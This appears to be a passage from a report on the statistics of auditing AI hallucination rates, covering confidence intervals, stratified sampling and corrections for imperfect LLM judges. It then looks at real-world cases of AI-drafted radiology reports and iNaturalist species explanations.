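Suppose experts check n captions drawn at random and find no errors. If a share e of the whole dataset is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives e ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 200 captions the upper limit is 1.5%, because any higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. BioCAP has about 9.5 million captions, so finding no errors in 200 could still leave up to about 143,000 false ones.

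If the experts do find errors, the auditor needs an interval around the observed share ê. The textbook formula, ê ± 1.96√(ê(1 − ê)/n), works badly when errors are rare. With no errors in the sample, its interval has zero width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for small sets of yes-or-no results:

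[ê + z²/2n ± z√(ê(1 − ê)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For samples under 100, Arawjo advises against the bootstrap, which resamples the audited items. Resampling a sample with no errors never produces one, so the bootstrap would also give a zero-width interval.

| Captions checked | Upper limit if none is wrong | False captions this allows in 9.5 million | Wilson interval if 5% are wrong |
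|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 285,000 | 2.2–11.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 143,000 | 2.7–9.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28,500 | 3.8–6.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9,500 | 4.3–5.8% |

The size of the dataset hardly affects these intervals. An audit of 1,000 captions is about as precise for a set of 100,000 as for one of 9.5 million.

The formulas require independent items. Wang and Li give BiomedCLIP's hallucination rate on HalluCXR as 61.9%, with an interval of 60.0–63.8%, which matches the textbook formula for 2,568 independent outputs. But the outputs came from 856 films of 220 patients, and BiomedCLIP gave the same answer to two of the three prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of machine-written reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single comments. A radiology audit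 could resample whole patients.

### Sampling rare species and diseases

A random sample contains few rare cases. HalluCXR has 21 films with a pneumothorax, so a random 200 of its 856 films would include about five. To learn the error rate on rare cases, an auditor can divide the dataset into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. The overall rate is then

ê = Σ wₕ êₕ

where wₕ is stratum h's share of the dataset and êₕ is the error rate in the sample from it.

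Suppose 1% of the captions in a dataset describe rarely photographed species. Experts check 140 captions of common species and find 7 wrong (5%), then check 60 of rare species and find 24 wrong (40%). Pooling the samples gives 31 wrong out of 200, or 15.5%, which greatly overstates the dataset's error rate because rare species make up 30% of the sample. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the dataset gives 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 40%, or 5.35%.

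The error rate on captions of rare species is 40%, with an interval of 29–53%, which can't be inferred from the overall rate. A simple random sample of 200 would have included about two of these captions. Oversampling them slightly widens the overall rate's margin of error, from about 3.1 to 3.6 percentage points.

Stratifying a sample can make the estimate less precise if the labels are divided poorly among the strata. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 points when every stratum received the same number of labels, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Giving larger strata proportionally more labels lowered the typical error to 2.46, and the best possible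 allocation, which also favours strata with more variable results, lowered it to 2.41.

The stated confidence was poorly calibrated, but this did not bias the estimates, because Choi and colleagues used it only to form the strata and then sampled randomly within each one.

Splitting the results by stratum also shows how much a published rate depends on the mix of cases. The table gives the HalluCXR hallucination rates of two models by type of film. The last row gives the rates recalculated for a hospital where 70% of films are normal and the others have the same mix of findings as in HalluCXR.

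| Films | Number | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 153 | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| One finding | 212 | 66.5% | 95.0% |
| Two or three findings | 241 | 66.7% | 92.8% |
| Four or more findings | 250 | 68.7% | 85.3% |
| All, as published | 856 | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| All, if 70% were normal | – | 82.6% | 57.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash has the lower published rate, but Qwen2-VL would do better wherever more than about a third of the films are normal.

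### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Wang and Li compared their judge, a Gemini model, with human annotators on 210 outputs. "Positive" here means that the output contains a hallucination.

| | Judge: positive | Judge: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: positive | 171 | 1 | 172 |
| Annotators: negative | 34 | 4 | 38 |

The judge's sensitivity s is 171/172, or 0.994. Its specificity c is 4/38, or 0.105, so it flagged 34 of the 38 outputs that the annotators considered clean.

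If a share e of a new set contains hallucinations, the judge will flag a share

p = e·s + (1 − e)(1 − c)

The first term is the hallucinations it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for e gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

e = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If the judge flags 95% of the new set, this gives 0.0553/0.0995, or about 56%.

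Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same 210 outputs to estimate how far the judge's rate is off. The judge flagged 205 of them (97.6%) and the annotators flagged 172 (81.9%), so the judge's rate was 15.7 points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's overall rate of 95% gives about 79%.

Both methods are special cases of one formula:

e = annotators' rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the new set − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

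For this example, e = 81.9% + λ × (95.0% − 97.6%). PPI sets λ to 1, so the drop of 2.6 points in the judge's rate lowers the estimate by 2.6 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction amounts to setting λ to 1/(s + c − 1). For this judge that is about 10, so the same drop lowers the estimate by 26 points. If the judge had flagged 97.6% of the new set, both methods would have given 81.9%.

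### What each method assumes about the new set

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new set, though the share of hallucinations may change. Under that assumption, a small drop in this judge's flag rate indicates a large drop in hallucinations, because the judge flags almost everything and its rate can barely move.

PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the new set. This holds if the labelled sample was drawn at random from the set the auditor wants to measure. The drop from 97.6% to 95% would then be mostly chance. If the judge flagged 95% of a large set, a random sample of 210 would contain five or fewer unflagged outputs about one time in 20.

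Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a labelled sample with a different proportion of correct answers from the new set. Their judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. When 25% of the labelled answers and 50% of the new ones are correct, PPI estimates on average that 40% of the new answers are correct. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true 50%, apart from sampling error.

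That advantage helps little with the HalluCXR judge, because its specificity was estimated from 38 clean outputs. The corrected rate would be 40% if the judge had passed three of them instead of four, and 65% if it had passed five. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the example, assuming a very large new set. The interval for the Rogan–Gladen correction uses a formula that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples.

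| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels alone | 81.9% | 77–87% |
| PPI | 79.3% | 74–84% |
| PPI with the best λ (0.63) | 80.2% | 75–85% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 55.6% | 33–97% |

These intervals treat the 210 outputs as a random sample. Wang and Li drew them from strata, so a real estimate would also need the stratum weights.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can produce an impossible negative error rate, which happens whenever a judge flags a smaller share of items than its measured false-alarm rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the judge's specificity on one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative. The judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had a specificity of 0.968 and a sensitivity of 0.871, so it would flag about 3.2% of items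 if none were truly positive and about 4.0% if 1% were. An auditor would therefore have to measure the judge's specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point to tell a caption dataset with 1% errors from a perfect one.

A judge that flags no errors does not show that the error rate is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure in an automated transaction system and reported a rate of 0% on one batch. The paper concludes that, without human labels, such a result puts no upper limit on the true rate.

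### Why a high F1 score hid the weakness

Wang and Li report an F1 score of 0.907 for the judge:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 342/377 = 0.907

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The F1 formula omits true negatives, so correctly recognising a clean output does not raise the score. A judge that flagged all 210 outputs would have an F1 of 0.901.

Wang and Li also report a Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of only 0.150. They call this a base-rate artifact because nearly all the labels were positive. That imbalance does lower κ, but it cannot explain a specificity of 0.105, which depends only on the clean outputs. A second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with Gemini on 97.4% of 2,158 outputs. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two judges that flag nearly every output will agree on nearly all of them.

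A keyword program, not this judge, produced the main HalluCXR rates. The program's published precision, sensitivity and κ on 250 annotated outputs are consistent with 165 true positives, 4 false positives, 10 false negatives and 71 true negatives. The table compares the two checkers. Youden's J is s + c − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the checker's labels and the annotators'.

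| Checker | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | 0.959 | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Judge model | 0.907 | 0.994 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The F1 scores differ by only 0.05, but the keyword program separates hallucinated from clean outputs far better. The Rogan–Gladen correction changes the models' range in the program's results only from 61.9–82.3% to about 64–87%. The judge's weakness matters more for the severity grades, most of which depend on the judge.

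### How many expert labels a judge saves

A judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise than the expert labels alone would. When an auditor uses PPI with the best λ, known as PPI++, each label is worth approximately

1 / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

labels without a judge, where n is the number of labelled items and N is the size of the whole set. If N is very large, the keyword program would make each label worth about 4.1, so 200 labels would be as informative as 820. The HalluCXR judge would make each worth 1.07, turning 210 labels into 224. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

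Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be for the Rogan–Gladen correction to give a more precise estimate than a direct audit with the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the easiest case, where half the items are wrong. Their formula implies that both must reach about 93% if a tenth of the items are wrong, and about 96% if a twentieth are.

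Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The number of labels they estimate the correction needs depends heavily on the case. For the judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, they estimate that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide when the judge accepts 30% of the new answers. (With an even split of labels, their formula gives closer to 13 points.) This case is unusually easy because the judge would accept 30% even if every answer were wrong, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the judge accepted 50%, 200 labels would leave an interval about 21 points wide.

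Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that with a large random sample of labels, PPI is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ is the most precise of all the methods for yes-or-no labels. They also estimated win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 41 to 49 human labels for each pair of models.

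| Method | Width of 90% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 76–96 |

By the textbook formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 23–26 points wide, so even the best correction seems to have brought no improvement here. The judges were poor (Youden's J of 0.14 to 0.46), and estimating λ from so few labels adds uncertainty.

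Images appear to make judging harder. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and calculated whether a Rogan–Gladen correction could reduce the number of human labels needed. It could for 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, but for none on MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images. As a judge on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers but also 40.2% of wrong ones. Even a fairly accurate judge could increase the number of labels needed. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many labels as a direct audit. The calculation favours the judges because it leaves out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to measure their error rates.

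### Comparing models with the same judge

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so rates measured on one model's outputs may not apply to another's. Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
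|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw results | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, with error rates from Qwen | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The correction with borrowed error rates made the mistake worse, and its interval excluded the true value. PPI++ gave the right winner but overstated the lead. PPI++ is less sensitive to a poor judge because λ, the weight on the judge's labels, shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate comes to depend on the human labels. In the Rogan–Gladen correction, λ grows as the judge gets worse.

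Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J for each model, with an interval, before using any correction. On mathematics questions, however, this check would not have revealed the problem, because the judge's J did not differ clearly between the models. Correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart. Any ranking of radiology models that corrects all their hallucination rates with one pooled set of judge error rates carries the same risk.

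### What no formula repairs

All these methods assume that the expert labels are correct. Suppose two biologists each check the same 1,000 captions, and one marks 4% as wrong and the other 9%. Their intervals are 3.0–5.4% and 7.4–10.9%. Checking more captions would narrow both intervals but would not make them agree, because the biologists are applying different standards. Radiologists who checked public X-ray labels disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Wang and Li's two annotators, who co-wrote the paper and had training in clinical informatics, settled their disagreements by discussion, so the validation counts do not show how often they disagreed. Reporting a separate rate for each expert would at least show the range.

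Experts can also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of false captions and find none in a sample of 200, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/(200 × 0.8), or 1.9%. Experts who know the judge's verdict may be more likely to agree with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labelling form, which could make the judge look more accurate than it is.

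Some claims cannot be checked from the image. A photograph may not show the underside of a shell, and a single frontal X-ray may not be enough to tell whether there is a small pneumothorax. Suppose experts check 200 claims and find 170 true, 6 false and 24 impossible to decide. The error rate in the sample is then between 3% and 15%, and a larger sample would not narrow that range. Leaving out the undecided claims gives 3.4%, which assumes that they are as accurate as the rest. An auditor measuring groundedness can count a visual detail as unsupported if the image does not show it, but checking whether the claim is true would require a specimen, another scan or the patient's later history.

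Finally, both corrections can fail when later cases differ from the labelled ones. PPI fails if the judge's average error changes, and the Rogan–Gladen correction fails if the judge's sensitivity or specificity changes. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* was wrong on 2.3% of items from one dataset, 7.5% from another and 21.8% from a third. Similarly, a judge validated on photographs of common birds could do much worse on obscure beetles, and the drop in accuracy would not show up in the old labels.

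New labels can solve this last problem. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that has people label a random share of items as the evaluation proceeds. Its intervals remain valid even if the auditor checks the results repeatedly and stops early. In simulations, they also remained valid when the judges were biased, shared most of their errors or all failed on the same 8% of items. Poor judges only increased the number of human labels needed. The simulated audits aimed to label 5–15% of the items, or 500 to 1,500.

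## Observation of real use in clinics, publications and citizen science

In real use, a person usually makes the last check. A radiologist edits the machine's draft, co-authors read the paper before it goes out, or volunteers correct a species label. Human checkers also have a sensitivity, the share of errors they catch. If a tenth of drafts contain a serious error and the radiologist catches 80% of those, 2% of the signed reports will still contain one, even if the radiologist adds no errors.

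### The "basilar ganglia" infarct

In May 2024, Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of medical models, in a blog post and a paper. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) includes a report that one of the models wrote on a CT scan of the head, as an example of a correct result. The report mentions an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning tissue that died in a past stroke. The brain has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, but it has no basilar ganglia.

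Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also works on AI, noticed the error and told Google. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Google employees called it a typo, and the company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), without announcing the edit. After Moore publicly criticised the edit, Google restored "basilar" and added a caption that describes the word as a common mis-transcription the model had learned from its training data and states that the meaning of the report is unchanged. The paper still contained the error, with no correction, when The Verge published its article in August 2025.

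Google's explanation is plausible, since a model trained on dictated reports can learn their mistakes, but a mistake learned this way is still a hallucination. "Left basilar" is also an ordinary phrase in chest reports, where it refers to the base of the left lung, and a radiologist's report elsewhere in the paper uses it.

How much harm the word could do is less clear. Many doctors would probably read it as "basal", and Google maintains that the model found a real infarct that the radiologist had missed. But Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the hospital group Providence, called the error "super dangerous", and The Verge notes that doctors typically treat problems in the two structures very differently. The model's next sentence also reports no infarction, and a reader would have to guess whether this means no recent one.

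The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication. They caught a subtler error in a chest X-ray example, where the model reported an increased front-to-back diameter of the chest. A radiologist pointed out that judging this usually requires a side view, and the paper labels the finding a hallucination. But nobody caught the non-existent structure in the next figure, perhaps because readers tend to correct a familiar phrase without noticing.

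Moore could spot the error from the text alone. If the model had instead invented an old infarct in the thalamus, a real part of the brain, outside readers would have needed the full scan to detect the error. Published cases therefore over-represent errors that are visible in the wording. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI, lists this case as Incident 1164, with The Verge's article as its only report. The number of such entries depends on what people notice and publicise, and there is usually no record of how many outputs the model produced.

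The paper contains better evidence of how often the model fabricates. A radiologist compared the model's reports on 92 head and neck scans with the images and the original reports, and judged that 53% would have led to correct care. In the reports with the most serious errors, about half the problems were missed findings and half were hallucinations, such as cysts or bleeding around the brain. Only 45% of the reports on the 27 normal scans would have led to correct care. A normal scan has no findings to miss, so the other 15 or so reports must have contained fabrications. An invented bleed endangers a patient more than a misnamed structure does, and a reader cannot detect it without looking at the scan.

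### Drafts in live use at Northwestern

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) examines machine-written drafts of X-ray reports in Northwestern Medicine's 12-hospital system. The hospital system's own model, with about 0.2 billion parameters, drafted a report within seconds of each X-ray. Radiologists could open the draft in their usual software, edit it and sign it. The researchers compared 11,980 reports written this way with 11,980 that the same radiologists wrote before they started using the drafts.

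The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, a saving of 15.5%. In half of the chest reports, the words that radiologists added, deleted or replaced came to at least 31% of the draft's length. In half of the reports on other parts of the body, they came to at least 63%. Some of these changes were matters of style, so the percentages do not measure how many drafts were wrong.

Other radiologists rated the quality of 400 reports written with drafts and 400 written without them, not knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, but with groups of this size the study could have missed an important one. If 5% of the reports in both groups contained a serious error, the margin of error on the difference would be about three percentage points either way.

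Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to a signed report, and found 16 before the drafts and 17 with them. Numbers this small are compatible with anything from half as many errors to twice as many. An addendum also requires somebody to notice the mistake. Only about 0.14% of reports had one, and reviewers who deliberately look for errors find far more.

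The study also tested whether the drafts could identify patients with an unexpected pneumothorax who needed urgent attention. The system searched the drafts written for 97,651 X-rays without showing its alerts to clinicians.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| X-rays flagged | 78 |
| Flagged, and the radiologist's report confirmed a pneumothorax | 56 |
| Flagged, but not confirmed | 22 |
| Urgent cases identified later from the radiologists' reports | 33 |
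| Urgent cases that the system had flagged | 24 |
| Urgent cases that it had missed | 9 |

The 22 unconfirmed flags suggest that the model seldom invents an urgent pneumothorax. They don't measure its full fabrication rate, because the system ignored small cases and all other findings. With nine missed cases, sensitivity was 73% (interval about 56–85%). In eight of them, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft reported no significant one.

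The true sensitivity could be lower, because it was measured against the radiologists' final reports. If a draft omitted a pneumothorax and the radiologist accepted the omission, the case would not appear among the 33. The effect was probably small, since only some of the radiologists had access to the drafts.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists could choose whether to open a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for films where they expected them to help. A comparison group without the drafts showed no change in speed over the period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the time saved. Eight of the 14 authors reported patents or patent applications, and one had licensed patents to Northwestern Medicine.

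The same group has since extended the work to 52,230 CT studies. Carey reports in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* that efficiency rose by nearly a quarter.

### Aidoc's evaluation of First Read

A larger evaluation suggests that accuracy improved. First Read, made by the medical AI company Aidoc, drafts reports on X-rays and CT scans. On 30 November 2026, Aidoc released preliminary results from more than 20,000 cases. Specialist radiologists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which had started as First Read drafts. The table gives the results from Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

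| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Aidoc describes the drop in significant discrepancies as 45% for CT reports and 31% for chest X-ray reports. The absolute drop was 20 per 1,000 CT reports and 15 per 1,000 chest X-ray reports.

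These results are compatible with Northwestern's. If Northwestern's reports had contained errors at the rates Aidoc found for chest X-rays, its reviewers would have seen about 19 in the 400 reports without drafts and 13 in the 400 with them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Aidoc's discrepancy rates for chest X-rays are also more than 20 times Northwestern's rate of addenda. The hospitals and definitions differ, but a gap this large suggests that corrections to signed reports reveal only a small part of the error.

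Aidoc, which sells clinical AI, chose when to release the results and which to highlight. A company has less reason to publicise an evaluation in which its drafts made no difference, so the published results may be better than is typical. Whether the improvement can be attributed to First Read also depends on how similar the cases and radiologists were in the two groups.

### When the draft is wrong

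A lower overall error rate can hide new errors. A fall from 44 to 24 significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports could mean that the drafts prevented 20 and introduced none, or that they prevented 35 and introduced 15. Northwestern's peer review has the same limitation, because it combined reports that began with correct drafts and those that began with wrong ones.

The invented figures in this table show how a tool could produce Aidoc's overall result for chest X-rays while making radiologists less accurate whenever its draft is wrong.

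| Films | Share of all films | Errors without drafts | Errors with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft would be correct | 90% | 4% | 1% |
| Draft would be wrong | 10% | 12% | 24% |
| All | 100% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

In this example, a patient whose film misleads the model is twice as likely as before to get a wrong report. The hospital would see only the improvement in the bottom row.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Jonathan Chen of Stanford told The Verge that people become complacent when a system is right most of the time. Shah gave the example of software that expands a doctor's shorthand into instructions for patients. After enough correct expansions, the doctor stops reading them and will miss a wrong one. By this reasoning, a more accurate model could make each remaining error harder to catch.

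Aidoc accepts that errors and automation bias can be a problem for drafting tools (Hall, 2026, *Aidoc's First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). The size of their effect is still uncertain, because neither Northwestern's overall comparison nor Aidoc's overall rates can separate it from the benefit of correct drafts.

Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, told The Verge that AI drafts contain so many hallucinations that most radiologists could not work by editing them. Northwestern's time savings are evidence against this, at least for X-rays and a model trained on the hospital system's own reports. Gichoya had tested a different Google model, MedGemma. It correctly diagnosed a problem on a rib X-ray when the prompt included the patient's age and sex, but described the same X-ray as normal when the prompt asked only what was visible. A radiologist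 who receives one draft cannot tell whether a different prompt would have changed the findings.

Models may also make errors where radiologists most need help. In a debate published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dr Hong argued that models still struggle with certain rare and subtle findings and fill them in with hallucinations. Hong concluded that AI can help draft reports but is not ready to sign them. This protects patients only if the person who signs can detect the errors, and subtle findings are hard for people to verify too.

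Providence adds what Shah calls confabulation alerts to its systems that use AI. These alerts could point doctors to doubtful passages, but they have the same weaknesses as other automatic checkers. A doctor who relies on them may read the unmarked passages less carefully.

### What the US regulator has decided

First Read is not yet on the market. Aidoc (2026) announced in June 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted it a Breakthrough Device Designation for chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*, this status is meant to speed up access to technologies that address an unmet need in severe disease. It does not permit a company to sell the device. MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting* states that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved First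 Read, and that the designation concerns four life-threatening findings.

The FDA has cleared other Aidoc software, BriefCase-Triage, for the narrower task of alerting radiologists to scans that may be urgent. The FDA (2025) classified it as triage and notification software and cleared it as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

When a triage tool raises a false alarm, a scan moves up the queue and a radiologist still writes the report, whereas a false sentence in a software-drafted report can enter the patient's record. A draft also covers much more than four findings, so showing that a tool detects those four reliably would not show that the rest of its text is true.

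Northwestern built its own model and used it in live care during the study. A review board approved the study and waived the requirement for patient consent because collecting the data posed minimal risk. That decision was not an assessment of the drafts' accuracy.

### Explanations for iNaturalist's volunteers

iNaturalist's software already suggests a species for a volunteer's photograph, but it gives no reasons. In a 2024 post, iNaturalist noted that experienced volunteers often supply the reasons themselves, in short remarks that explain how a frog, for example, differs from a similar species. The organisation was interested in whether vision-language models could do the same.

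In 2025, iNaturalist accepted a $1.5 million grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, to build a prototype tool. According to Scientific American, the tool is meant to explain why the software suggests a species and how to tell that species from others. iNaturalist's announcement set accuracy as a goal, but many volunteers objected to the project. In *What is this*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one volunteer called the site "a source of truth" and warned that generative AI invents "statistically likely but baseless information", a problem the volunteer considered incurable.

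That goes further than the theory of Kalai and colleagues, who argue that hallucination is not inevitable for a system that can abstain. If the tool showed an experienced volunteer's remark instead of writing a new one, it could not invent a trait. But the remark might describe a feature not visible in the new photograph.

iNaturalist's usual safeguard is that other volunteers confirm or correct an identification. This checks the name more directly than the reason for it. Suppose the tool correctly names a moth and cites a coiled proboscis that the photograph does not show. Volunteers who agree with the name may confirm it and leave the explanation alone. Beginners, who have the most to gain from explanations, are the least able to notice a false one.

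Some might then repeat the false trait in their own remarks. If developers used those remarks to produce later explanations, the error would reappear, now attributed to a person. Shah described something similar in medicine, where a person recorded a cancer-positive result as negative and an AI tool repeated the mistake from the patient's notes.
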